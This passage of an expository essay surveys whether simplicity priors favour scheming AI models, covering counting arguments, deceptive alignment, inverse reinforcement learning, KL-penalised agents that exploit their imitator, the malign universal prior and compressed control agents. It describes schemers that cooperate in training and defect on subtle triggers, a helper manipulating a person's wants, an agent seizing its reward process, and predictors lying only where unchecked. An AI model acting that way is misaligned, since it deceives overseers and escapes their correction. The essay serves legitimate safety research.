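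This is suggestive, but the number of parameters is only a rough stand-in for running time, and a mild penalty needn't force a model down to the smallest size that fits. If the extra computation scheming needs outweighs what it saves by as much as Carlsmith estimates, a mild penalty might be enough. He mentions other ways to make scheming harder, such as putting models under time pressure, having them plan in writing that people can read, and setting traps that take more thought to detect. But he warns that both effects may be too small to matter next to ordinary choices such as when to stop training.

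### Are there simply more schemers?

Another argument for expecting schemers relies on counting goals rather than bits. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, while only a few goals would make a model honest. A model picked from all those that score well is therefore probably a schemer. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the general form: if a space holds many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

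*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) parodies the counting argument with the example of a network trained to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits. Almost none of those functions can add, so the counting argument predicts that the network will fail on new pairs, but in practice networks trained this way learn to add.

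Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on new cases, and got some that were nearly perfect in training but no better than chance elsewhere. The weights of these networks were usually close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to all possibilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it assigns depend on how we divide up the possibilities. A die has six faces, but it also has countless orientations, and if every orientation were equally likely, it would often come to rest on a corner.

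The usual reply is to count settings of a network's weights instead of functions, because many settings compute the same simple function. Suppose every program is 1,000 bits long. If a function needs only the first 100 bits, the other 900 can be anything, so 2^900 programs compute it. Only 2^800 programs compute a function that needs 200 bits. Counting programs this way amounts to preferring functions that need fewer bits, and it correctly predicts that networks generalise.

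A comment on Belrose and Pope's essay uses this to rebuild the argument about goals. A program containing "the goal is helpfulness" has to fix every bit of the goal, whereas one containing only "the goal is" can be followed by any bits, and nearly all the resulting goals are bad. This keeps the form of the counting argument, but the argument now depends on how many settings of a real network's weights correspond to each kind of goal, which researchers can't yet count for a large model.

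Another comment cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023) as evidence that the intended goal can be easy to learn. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to teach it to go for the coin, even though countless stranger rules also fitted those episodes. But this agent knew nothing about its training, so it could not have schemed. A model that can scheme could do well in every training episode whatever its long-term goal, so the episodes would not show which goal it had learned.

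Belrose and Pope's second parody, aimed at simplicity, is that a preference for simplicity should make networks overfit, because giving the same answer to everything outside the training set is simpler than adding. This parody is weaker than the first, because a rule that adds 992 particular pairs and answers zero to all others has to specify those pairs, which takes about 18,000 bits unless they follow a pattern. A schemer doesn't need such a list, because it can work out from its goal when to cooperate.

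They also question whether trained networks have a separate goal at all. On their view, a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and a "goal" is our summary of the resulting behaviour. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many operation plans, then picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Adding more plans would turn up some that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate. It wouldn't make the system blackmail the hospital's managers. The example illustrates well how a system can contain an objective without scheming to achieve it. It is less reassuring about a model trained to plan towards distant outcomes, because that training rewards habits of planning.

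Belrose and Pope argue that the known biases of neural networks also count against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, but a schemer has to start acting against its developers in response to a subtle cue. The network has to compute this sudden change in behaviour even if the schemer's goal and rule stay the same. If the bias applies to outputs, it would make the change harder to learn.

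Belrose and Pope put the chance that future systems will start scheming spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. In 2022 Hubinger estimated about a 90% chance of deceptive models if developers kept scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments indefinitely, though he asked readers not to take his numbers too seriously. The two estimates describe different conditions, but such a large gap suggests that the arguments do little to settle the question. Carlsmith takes a looser version of the counting argument more seriously than the arguments from simplicity or speed, but mainly as a reason to be agnostic.

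### What the model learns first

These comparisons are between finished models, but the path of training could matter more. Some sceptics think deception is unlikely by default because of the order in which a model learns things. A schemer needs a long-term goal, and it must know that it is in training and what its trainers reward. A language model first learns to predict text, which gives it concepts such as following directions and behaving ethically, but probably no plans that reach beyond the next word. When developers then train it to be helpful, gradient descent can attach its behaviour to those concepts before it has a long-term goal to protect.

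The sceptics add that gradient descent favours small steps that reduce the loss immediately. Scheming is worthwhile only for a model that both cares about the more distant future and understands its training, so a small step towards either property would bring no reward from scheming until the other was in place. But a model could acquire both properties for other reasons. Developers may want it to plan far ahead, and knowing its own situation is useful for many tasks.

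Hubinger describes how a small change could make a model deceptive. Suppose a model understands its training well but still pursues a crude substitute for the intended goal, such as collecting coins in the current game. Extending that goal to all future coins would give the model a reason to use everything it knows about its trainers' wishes, so its score would rise sharply. Training would then no longer correct the goal, because any other long-term goal would produce the same score.

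Kirk doubts that the change is as simple as it sounds. The model's world model and search procedure must handle the distant future, and some substitute goals, such as finishing up when the task is nearly over, make no sense without a time limit. He also doubts that a model's understanding would improve so much faster than its goals. The model may develop a good concept of the training objective because it is already using that concept as a target. In that case, the goal would improve along with the understanding, and there would be no sudden gain from scheming.

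If the order of learning determines whether a model becomes honest or deceptive, a preference for simple finished models has less influence than either side of the simplicity argument assumes. Developers would have more control through the order of training, for instance by teaching a model to follow directions on short tasks before giving it long ones.

### Complicated values and cheap concepts

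Hubinger's argument relies heavily on the idea that human values are complicated. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) makes this point in terms of shortcuts. Acting on human values may require many rules, exceptions and fine moral distinctions. A cruder strategy could be much simpler and still satisfy the developers' specification on most training inputs, and a preference for simplicity would then favour it.

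The opposing view is that human concepts are natural, meaning that anything that learns to model the world well will discover them. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues associate John Wentworth with the related idea that networks may learn similar structures because those structures exist in the world. If honesty and harm are natural in this sense, a capable model will have concepts of them whatever its goal is, and it can use those concepts as a goal while adding little complexity.

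These two views are easier to reconcile than they look, because they concern different lengths. Up to a small correction,

K(world and values) = K(world) + K(values, given the world).

Describing a person fully, down to the last memory, would take an enormous number of bits, but picking that person from a list of the world's eight billion people takes only 33. Human values could likewise be very complicated and still take few bits to specify for a model that already understands people.

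The right concept could take few bits to specify and the model could still use a wrong one. In the list of people, the entry for a stranger takes as many bits as the entry for a friend. A world model that contains the concept of what is good for people will also contain the concepts of what people approve of and what a judge with known weaknesses will reward. If the judge makes systematic mistakes, the last concept fits the training data best, and nothing in the calculation makes it longer than the others.

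The intended goal may also be less definite than the arguments imply. Hubinger says there is essentially only one model with exactly the intended goal. Charlie Steiner replied that he wouldn't want an AI to copy his decisions, because he would like help with situations too complicated for him to understand. There are several ways to extend a person's values to such situations. Steiner agreed that honest models would still be much rarer than deceptive ones. But a developer who hopes for a short pointer to the intended goal must first decide which extension it should point to.

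### Equal scores, different insides

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that developers can't tell from good training performance which algorithm a network has learned or how it will behave when conditions change. Theirs is a position paper and reports no new experiments on scheming, but it proposes a measure of a solution's complexity that researchers can estimate for a trained network, unlike the length of its goal.

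The measure, called the local learning coefficient, comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks. It describes how much the weights can vary around a solution without raising the loss much. Suppose one weight w is best at zero. If the loss is w², it stays below a small tolerance ε for weights within √ε of zero. If the loss is w⁴, the range extends to the fourth root of ε, which is wider. The coefficient is the exponent of ε in these ranges, so it is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. A lower coefficient means a broader basin and, in this theory, a simpler solution.

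For large n, the theory gives the Bayesian cost of the region around a solution u, after n training examples, as approximately

n × loss(u) + λ(u) × log n,

where λ(u) is the local learning coefficient and the logarithm is natural. The region with the lower cost has the higher probability. Suppose a simple but misaligned solution has a loss 0.001 higher than the intended one and a coefficient 20 lower. The misaligned solution is more probable as long as n/log n is below 20,000, which means up to about 250,000 examples. After that the intended solution is more probable. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use this comparison to argue that training could settle on a misaligned solution even if the data specify the intended behaviour perfectly.

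A schemer would be harder to get rid of than the misaligned solution in this example. If the schemer matches the honest model's loss exactly, the first term is the same for both, and the odds are n raised to the difference between their coefficients. With a difference of 1 and a million examples, the formula favours the simpler model by about a million to one, and more data of the same kind would strengthen that preference. The formula makes the simplicity argument precise, but it doesn't determine which of the two models would have the lower coefficient.

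Ordinary training may not follow these odds, because most of the theory's results concern Bayesian inference, and gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the most probable weights. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one encouraging experiment, in which Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to work out linear relationships from examples in their input. The networks first approached a general solution, with a lower estimated coefficient, and later moved to one based on memorising the training tasks, with a higher estimated coefficient. This matches the formula's prediction if more training steps act like more data.

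In that experiment the simpler solution generalised, but in the worrying alignment scenario the simpler solution is the dangerous one, so the coefficient can't serve as a safety score. It might help researchers notice when a network changes from one kind of solution to another, but they would still have to find out what the new solution does. The coefficient is also estimated from the loss on a particular set of data, so a trigger that never appears in those data, such as the factors of RSA-2048, would be hard to detect.

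Researchers could train a deceptive model on purpose and compare its coefficient with that of an honest model with equal scores. This would test whether one kind of deception is simpler than one kind of honesty for that network. It wouldn't show which kind ordinary training would produce, because the researchers would have chosen the goals themselves. The fine-tuning experiments on bad advice have a similar limit, since they reward bad answers openly, while a schemer would have to arise from training that rewards good ones. A more direct test of the simplicity argument would vary the complexity of the training objective and keep examples of deception out of the data. Hubinger's account implies that scheming should become more likely as the objective becomes more complicated, while Carlsmith's implies little change, because a capable model already has the concepts it needs.

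ARC, the Alignment Research Center, is trying to develop methods that use a network's weights to estimate some property of its behaviour, such as its expected loss, without running the network on samples. In principle, such a method could account for inputs that nobody knows how to produce. The plan still lacks several parts, including a way to handle real inputs, such as the questions people ask ChatGPT, and a mathematical definition of the behaviour that developers want to reward.

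## Can a simplicity prior recover what people want, or keep an agent close to it?

Developers who can't define the behaviour they want could let a machine work it out by watching people. Many different wishes can explain the same behaviour, and a simplicity prior is one way to choose between them. However, a machine that relies on one can predict people perfectly and still conclude that they want the opposite of what they do want.

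### What a bad chess player wants

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer people's goals from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and blind spots. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts from it.

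Suppose Dora plays chess badly. She looks one move ahead, brings her queen out early and often loses it. Most people who watched her would say that she wants to win but isn't very good at it. Other pairs of planner and reward produce exactly the same moves, and a machine that believed in one of them would "help" her very differently:

| Planner | Reward | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|
| Looks one move ahead and overlooks threats to the queen | Winning | Suggest better moves |
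| Makes Dora's moves whatever the reward is | Zero for everything | Nothing in particular |
| Always picks the action with the highest reward | 1 point for any move Dora would make, 0 for others | Keep her playing exactly as she does |
| Always picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 point for any move Dora would make, 0 for others | Steer her away from her own moves |
| Pursues the opposite of its reward, as clumsily as Dora pursues winning | Losing | Help her lose |

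Watching Dora play more games wouldn't resolve the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what a person would do in every possible situation, and it still remains. Asking Dora what she wants wouldn't resolve it either, because her answer is more behaviour, and a planner that produces her moves regardless of the reward can produce her answers in the same way.

A simplicity prior doesn't help much, because the absurd pairs are short. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces Dora's behaviour takes 10,000 bits. Any planner and reward that fit her behaviour also form a program that reproduces it, so no such pair can be much shorter than that. The pair whose planner ignores its reward needs only the 10,000-bit program and a short instruction to ignore the reward. The pair whose planner picks the highest reward needs the same program and an instruction to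 award a point for each action that matches the program's output. If such an instruction takes 20 bits, these pairs are within about 20 bits of the minimum. The pair in which Dora wants to lose is the sensible pair with two minus signs added, so the two are about equally long.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is usually longer than the absurd ones, because a sensible account has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad each one is. They give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes how much people will pay for something. A full account of a shopper would have to specify the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what counts as irrational vary between cultures and within one person over time, which suggests that behaviour alone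 doesn't contain this information. If specifying it took 500 extra bits, the absurd pairs would be about 2^480 times as probable as the sensible one under the prior.

Chess is an easy case because its rules define winning, and most of life has no such rules. The shortest program for Dora's moves may well be a weak chess engine that tries to win, in which case the sensible pair would be slightly shorter than its rivals. But a difference of a few bits could disappear in another programming language.

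Changing the measure of complexity doesn't make the method work. A penalty on running time fails because the planner that ignores its reward runs about as fast as the program for Dora's behaviour. Limiting only the reward's complexity fails because no reward is simpler than zero for everything. Limiting only the planner's complexity fails because "pick the highest reward" is a very simple planner. One could require the two parts to be about equally complex, but then one absurd pair could cover half of Dora's positions and a different absurd pair the other half. A programming language with a one-symbol command for the sensible pair would give the right answer, but its designer would already have to know what Dora wants.

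### Assumptions that break the tie

People often guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" that observation alone can't supply. These are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and a machine would need some of them too.

Researchers most often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. This assumption rules out planners that ignore their reward or pursue its opposite. If Dora's mistakes were random slips, an observer who assumed noisy rationality would reach the right conclusion, because she would make good moves more often than bad ones. But Dora makes the same mistake in every game, bringing her queen out early. The observer would conclude that she likes having her queen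 out, and would help her do it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues showing that repeated mistakes like this mislead the method. They also warn that a wrong model of someone's reward can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

A weaker assumption does less harm if it is wrong, but it rules out fewer possibilities. One early attempt started with a noisily rational planner and let it adapt to the behaviour of a person with systematic biases. Armstrong and Mindermann thought this approach was promising.

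Another option is to look at how a person or program reaches a decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Her call fits either goal, even though they are opposites. An observer could tell them apart by seeing whether she reasoned from the cards or from Bob's manner, but that requires another assumption, about which part of her brain represents the cards.

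Even the right pair might not make a machine safe. A machine that has inferred that Dora wants to win and plays badly can get her more reward by taking over her moves. It could also gain by changing what she wants. Suppose Dora's own games are worth 10 points to her, and the machine assigns a 1% chance to the hypothesis that she truly wants whatever it persuades her to want. It finds a craving it can easily satisfy, which is worth 600 points if that hypothesis is right and leaves her with 5 points if it is wrong. The expected value of manipulating her is 0.01 × 600 + 0.99 × 5 = 10.95 points, which is more than 10, so the machine does it. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their framework has no concept of mental integrity or self-determination to prevent this.

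### Staying close to an imitator

Developers can avoid the question of what people want by keeping an agent close to what people do. They first train a model to imitate people, then train it further to earn rewards while penalising it for departing from the imitator. The usual penalty is β times the KL divergence between the two, the measure of wasted bits introduced earlier, though machine learning researchers often count it in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this penalty. It gives each answer y a probability proportional to

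(the imitator's probability of y) × e^(reward of y / β).

Suppose the imitator gives an odd answer 1 time in 10,000 and an ordinary one otherwise, and the odd answer earns 1 more point of reward. With β = 1, the odd answer's probability rises only to about 0.03%. With β = 0.1, it rises to about 69%. An answer that the imitator would never give stays at zero probability, however large its reward. This makes the penalty attractive for safety, provided the imitator rules out the worst behaviour.

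Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that penalising an agent for diverging from a good imitator of a person won't ensure that the agent stays close to the person. Suppose the person never takes a certain action, but the imitator can't be sure of this and gives it a 1% chance. The KL divergence from the person to the imitator is only about 0.015 bits, so the imitator counts as very accurate. An agent that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, yet its KL divergence from the person is infinite because it sometimes takes an action the person never would.

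The problem gets worse in new situations if the imitator uses a simplicity prior. Any hypothesis about how a person behaves has an altered version that adds the clause "until it first snows on a Sunday, and after that, do whatever earns the most reward". If it has never snowed on a Sunday, the two versions fit the record equally well. If the clause takes 30 bits to write, an imitator based on the universal prior gives the altered versions at least about a billionth of its total weight, however much data it has. An agent that starts maximising reward on the first snowy Sunday therefore incurs a total penalty of at most about 30 bits over the rest of its life.

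Their theorem generalises the example. After any event that has never happened before, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator within a limit. This limit is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the event, the reward and a target level of reward, plus a small constant for the code that searches for a plan. It doesn't depend on how well the person behaved or how long the agent acts.

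More training data helps only by including some simple events that hadn't happened before, and there are always others that still haven't. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite their developers' enormous data sets.

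The theorem proves only that such a policy exists, so an agent would still have to find it. Whether the policy is harmful depends on the reward. Cohen and colleagues worry about an agent that could get the highest reward by seizing control of the process that rewards it. They still prefer KL divergence to the alternatives they considered. If developers instead limited the total variation distance (the largest difference in the probabilities two policies give to any set of outcomes), only reward-maximising actions would gain probability, even with a perfect imitator.

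### A teacher who says nothing

The researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral wrote a student's lines in a conversation, and an agent wrote the teacher's. The agent earned between 0 and 1 point for each student reply, depending on how positive another program judged it to be. Mixtral also served as the imitator. The researchers capped the agent's divergence from the imitator at 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, instead of penalising it for each nat.

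With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty lines. The student then replied with empty lines too, which counted as neutral and earned half a point, and because these exchanges were short, more of them fit into the conversation. Most of the penalty came from the first few empty lines. Once the conversation contained several, Mixtral itself predicted more, so continuing added very little to the penalty. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly its whole budget on the same strategy and succeeded only some of the time.

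A budget of 10 nats is enough to make something that happens in about one in 22,000 conversations happen in every one. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was much further from real teachers than from the model of them.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts. It judged Mixtral's own teacher better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of pairs, and more complex or unpredictable in 96%. The figures were 85% and 71% against the 10-nat agent. When the conversation was longer but the budget stayed the same, silences were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because the switch used up budget only once. Developers who look at the average divergence per word could therefore miss a large change in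 behaviour.

The experiment is much milder than the theorem, since a silent teacher isn't dangerous and Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian imitator. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't confirm one step of their argument, that policies with nearly the highest reward tend to be simple because they maximise reward. In the experiment, silence happened to be both simple and highly rewarded. But the experiment does show an agent exploiting a simple behaviour to which its imitator gave too much probability.

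### Asking when the hypotheses disagree

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a more pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had developed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It ranks its hypotheses about the person by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives it. If these probabilities add up to less than 1, the shortfall is the probability that the imitator asks for help.

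Suppose three hypotheses about a driver have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α is 0.2. The first two stay, but the third is dropped because it would need a weight of at least 0.2. At a broken traffic light, the first hypothesis gives braking a 90% chance and driving on a 10% chance. The second gives braking 70% and sounding the horn 30%. The imitator therefore brakes with a probability of 70%, never drives on or sounds the horn, and asks a person what to do in the other 30% of cases.

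If the true description of the driver is among the remaining hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the driver would. A KL penalty for departing from the imitator is then at least as strict as one for departing from the driver. The clause about snowy Sundays no longer helps the agent, because the plain hypothesis without that clause can keep an action's probability low.

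Keeping the true description with 99% probability requires α to be below a hundredth of that description's starting weight. For a description of 100 bits, this is about 8 × 10^(−33), so a vast number of other hypotheses could also have a veto. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests for help become rarer, in the sense that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over all time. This would be true if the probability fell as 1/√t, but a person would still have to answer about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

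Nobody has built this imitator at full scale, because the calculation is intractable. Cohen and colleagues suggest substituting a group of separately trained models, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible. They also accept that keeping an agent close to human behaviour could limit how far it surpasses people.

### Agents inside the universal prior

A more cautious plan is to build a predictor that weighs programs by length, instead of an agent. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that even a predictor could be dangerous if it used the universal prior. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument with examples.

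The universal prior penalises a program's length but not its running time. One program could predict what somebody will type next by simulating that person and the room around them. Another could simulate the whole universe from its beginning and pick out the typing. The second might be shorter, because the early universe may be easier to describe than the room. A third could simulate a different universe with simpler laws, in which somebody has a reason to simulate ours.

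Very short rules can produce complicated worlds. In Conway's Game of Life, each cell on a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive, and programmers have written the rules in fewer than 100 bytes of code. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify a universe in which intelligent beings evolve. Beings who understood their own physics could work out that their universe is one of the programs other people use to make predictions. They could also find a place in their universe from which a short program would be likely to read its output.

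Such beings would have a reason to write accurate predictions there until somebody in another universe was about to make an important decision, and then to write a false one. According to a comment on *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, they would simulate many civilisations, find the data to which each applies the universal prior, and choose targets by how much they would gain from corrupting the predictions.

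Xu argues that a program that predicts honestly and later turns dishonest need not be longer than one that stays honest, because it needs no code for the switch. It contains only the laws of a universe, whose inhabitants work out the strategy themselves, much as a schemer would work out from its goal when to cooperate.

The inhabitants would also save bits by being selective. An honest program has to specify which of countless data streams it predicts, while the inhabitants could concentrate on the decisions that matter, in civilisations whose version of the prior favours the inhabitants' universe. Xu estimates, without data, that between one in a million and one in a billion civilisations have such a prior, and that one decision in a thousand matters. Using the one-in-a-billion figure, their selectivity is worth about 40 bits, or a factor of a trillion.

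### How far the argument reaches

Simulating other civilisations would take enormous computing power, which the inhabitants might prefer to use for something else. Xu answers that they could use the same computation to influence many targets. Different universes might also push predictions in different directions and cancel out. But weights fall so steeply with length that the simplest universe might dominate, and 100 equally weighted universes could avoid cancelling out if each tried to interfere only 1% of the time.

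Penalising running time seems a more direct solution, since a universe has to run for a very long time before its inhabitants can make predictions. But the penalty Xu discusses is the logarithm of the running time, so running 10^100 times as long adds only about 332 bits. Choosing the prior's programming language at random, using historical details that are hard to simulate, might also help, because the inhabitants wouldn't know which version of the prior to target.

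In a review of Xu's essay, John Wentworth raises the stronger objection that, with enough data, a program that keeps making false predictions loses its influence. This follows from the guarantee that limits the mistakes of Solomonoff's weighted vote. Wentworth points out that the guarantee no longer applies if the predictions affect the world, because the world then contains the predictor, which isn't computable. He therefore blames the situation in which people use the prior as much as the prior itself.

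But a reply under the same review notes that malign programs could be honest when someone will check the answer and lie only about important decisions that give no feedback, and that one such lie might be enough to cause harm. Its writer still thinks the problem is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases, because it arises only when a predictor is far weaker than the agents inside its hypotheses.

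No real system uses the universal prior, and it is unclear whether the malign prior argument applies to approximations. Given Neth's objection to approximations, we can't assume that they have the ideal prior's guarantees or its malign programs. A comment on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* makes a similar point about any robot we could build. In the essay, published in 2025, Cole Wyeth gives the argument more credit than he once did, though he still has many reservations. He thinks the universal prior is mistaken because it doesn't account for the predictor being part of the world it predicts, which could leave room for an attack.

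Nobody has seriously estimated how many short programs contain scheming civilisations, so the argument shows at most that this could happen. But it does give a good reason not to treat accurate predictions on cases people can check as proof of honesty on cases they can't.

### Averaging, vetoes and Scientist AI

A more promising use of simplicity priors is to keep several hypotheses under consideration. Suppose a hospital asks whether a new pump setting is safe. The simplest hypothesis that fits the data has 90% of the weight and predicts no harm, while a longer one has 10% and predicts harm half the time. Choosing the simplest hypothesis puts the risk at zero. Averaging the two puts it at 5%, and taking the worse forecast puts it at 50%, with the extra caution in both cases coming from the longer hypothesis.

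Unlike averaging, a veto might protect against a malign program with most of the weight. If an honest hypothesis is among those that have to agree, the system responds to a lie by asking for help instead of giving a false answer. According to a comment on Xu's essay, this kind of safeguard stops working once malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999% of the weight, so an honest hypothesis can be at most about 30 bits longer than they are. If the malign programs had the 40-bit advantage from Xu's guesses, the threshold α would have to be below one in a trillion. Many strange hypotheses would then also have a veto, and the system might ask for help constantly.

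Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the paper on KL penalties, and his colleagues propose a different kind of system in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would form theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions, allowing for its own uncertainty, but it would have no goals to pursue in the world. One of its main uses would be to help researchers build more capable AI safely, which Bengio and his colleagues consider an especially dangerous task to give to agents.

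Bengio and colleagues suggest ways to stop goals from emerging. The system's training objective would not depend on its interactions with the real world, so training would not reward it for influencing events. Users could also ask it only counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody ever read its answer. A prediction about that imagined world can't be self-fulfilling, which addresses the feedback that Wentworth identified. But people will read the answer and act on it, so the imagined world has to be close enough to the real one for the answer to be useful.

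Both vetoes and averages depend on which hypotheses a real system keeps. Suppose a pump controller with a dose limit takes 15 more bits to describe than one without, and both fit all the training cases. The longer controller then has about 1/33,000 of the shorter one's weight. If these were the only two candidates, a pessimistic imitator with α set to 1/100,000 would keep both and call a nurse when they disagreed about an unusually large dose. Fifty neural networks trained on the same cases might all learn the shorter rule, as Shah and colleagues' networks all learned the same simple feature. They would then agree on the overdose.

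## Does simplicity make behaviour predictable, and does that reduce harm?

If fifty networks would all give the same overdose, a hospital that catches one doing it can predict what the other forty-nine will do, which helps if the hospital finds out in time. A preference for simplicity might make retraining produce the same solution again, make behaviour on new cases easier to forecast, or make behaviour vary less. Experiments with simulated robots and cars suggest that some penalties make behaviour steadier and easier to forecast. There is much less evidence that penalties make separate training runs produce the same solution.

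### Agents that pay for what they observe

A car that only has to stay in its lane may receive millions of bits from its camera, but it needs very few of them. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, therefore made agents pay for information. They used reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by giving it points for what it achieves. At each step the agent turns its observation s into a short summary z and chooses its action from z alone. It also forecasts each summary from the one before it and the action it took. Training maximises the total over time of

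reward − λ × [log₂ φ(z | s) − log₂ m(z | previous z and action)].

Here φ is the probability the agent gives the summary after observing s, m is the probability its forecast gave the same summary beforehand, and λ is the penalty per bit. Suppose the agent sees that the car ahead is braking and is certain of it, so φ is 1. The observation uses 4 bits if the forecast had given braking a probability of 1/16, 1 bit if it had given 1/2, and no bits if it had been certain of braking. The agent can use fewer bits by forecasting better or by staying in situations it can forecast well.

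Both effects appeared in a driving simulator that rewarded speed without collisions. Agents with a tight limit on information overtook fewer cars, and on a road where they couldn't overtake, they left a larger gap to the car in front. Agents used more bits when another car was within 15 metres, so a compressed agent could save bits by staying more than 30 metres behind. None of the rewards included a term for caution. The agents became cautious because the dangerous situations on this road were also hard to predict, which won't be true everywhere. A hospital robot with the same penalty might save bits by keeping patients in bed, since patients who walk about are less predictable.

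The compressed agents also coped better with disturbances. When Eysenbach and colleagues withheld observations at random, these agents kept more of their reward than agents that relied on a separately trained forecasting model. When an attacker disturbed a simulated four-legged robot, agents using 3 or more bits per observation flipped over, while those using fewer stayed upright.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that agents using few bits will often earn less reward in training than unrestricted ones, and they think this limitation probably can't be removed. Agents trained with their method did earn more than agents compressed in older ways. With a limit of 0.3 bits per observation, a simulated walker earned 3,562 points, against 1,978 and about 530 under the older methods.

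They also prove that an agent using C bits in an episode loses at most √(C/2) of the highest possible return if it ignores its observations and acts on its own forecasts. This bound is 10% at C = 0.02 but reaches 100% at C = 2, where it becomes uninformative. The walker passes 2 bits after seven observations, so the case for its predictability rests on the experiments.

### Agents that repeat themselves

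Walking and running are repetitive, so their sequences of actions can be compressible. In *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023) subtracted α times a measure of complexity from the reward at each step. One of their agents, LZ-SAC, uses LZ4, an ordinary file-compression program, and is penalised for the length that the next action adds to the compressed record of recent actions. Another agent, SPAC, trains a transformer to predict its next action from earlier ones and is penalised when the prediction is poor.

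The researchers trained each agent five times on eight simulated tasks, including running, swimming and balancing. In most tasks, LZ-SAC learned faster than SAC, the standard method it builds on, and it often finished with more reward. It never did worse than SAC. A preference for simple actions can therefore help an agent find good behaviour when that behaviour is repetitive.

SPAC's behaviour was simpler still. SPAC earned the most reward per bit of information in five of the eight tasks, and LZ-SAC did in the other three. But in the hopping, running and walking tasks, SPAC's total reward was about 75% of LZ-SAC's. In one task, its walker sent a constant signal to one joint and learned to push itself along mostly with its left leg.

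Noise in the observations cut LZ-SAC's average return to 28% of its noise-free value and plain SAC's to 30%. LZ-SAC still earned the most at every level of noise. The penalty raised its noise-free return but didn't make it less sensitive to noise, judged by the share of return lost. SPAC lost a smaller share, but its noise-free return was lower.

In the most direct test of forecasting, each agent chose 15 actions normally, then its model of action sequences supplied the rest without any observations. SPAC's transformer generally did best, and the LZ4-based model came close to it in running and walking. In swimming, random actions beat the transformer until the researchers gave it 25 starting actions.

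The fact that a transformer can forecast an agent's behaviour is only weak evidence that a person could. Saanum and colleagues point out that a powerful enough forecaster could also learn complicated sequences, so the penalty would no longer favour simple ones. They also note that SPAC benefits from actions that signal its next moves to the transformer. The objective does not require those signals to be meaningful to a human observer.

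### Do repeated training runs agree?

In simple models a penalty can force agreement. Take the receipt for 1 kilo of apples and 2 kilos of pears at 5 euros, where gradient descent without a penalty ends at prices that depend on its starting point. Adding (λ/2) × (w₁² + w₂²) to the loss leaves a single best answer,

w₁ = 5/(5 + λ) and w₂ = 10/(5 + λ).

With λ = 0.1, every run ends at about 0.98 euros for apples and 1.96 for pears. At these prices, the total is 4.90 euros instead of 5, so the penalty that makes the runs agree also introduces a small systematic error.

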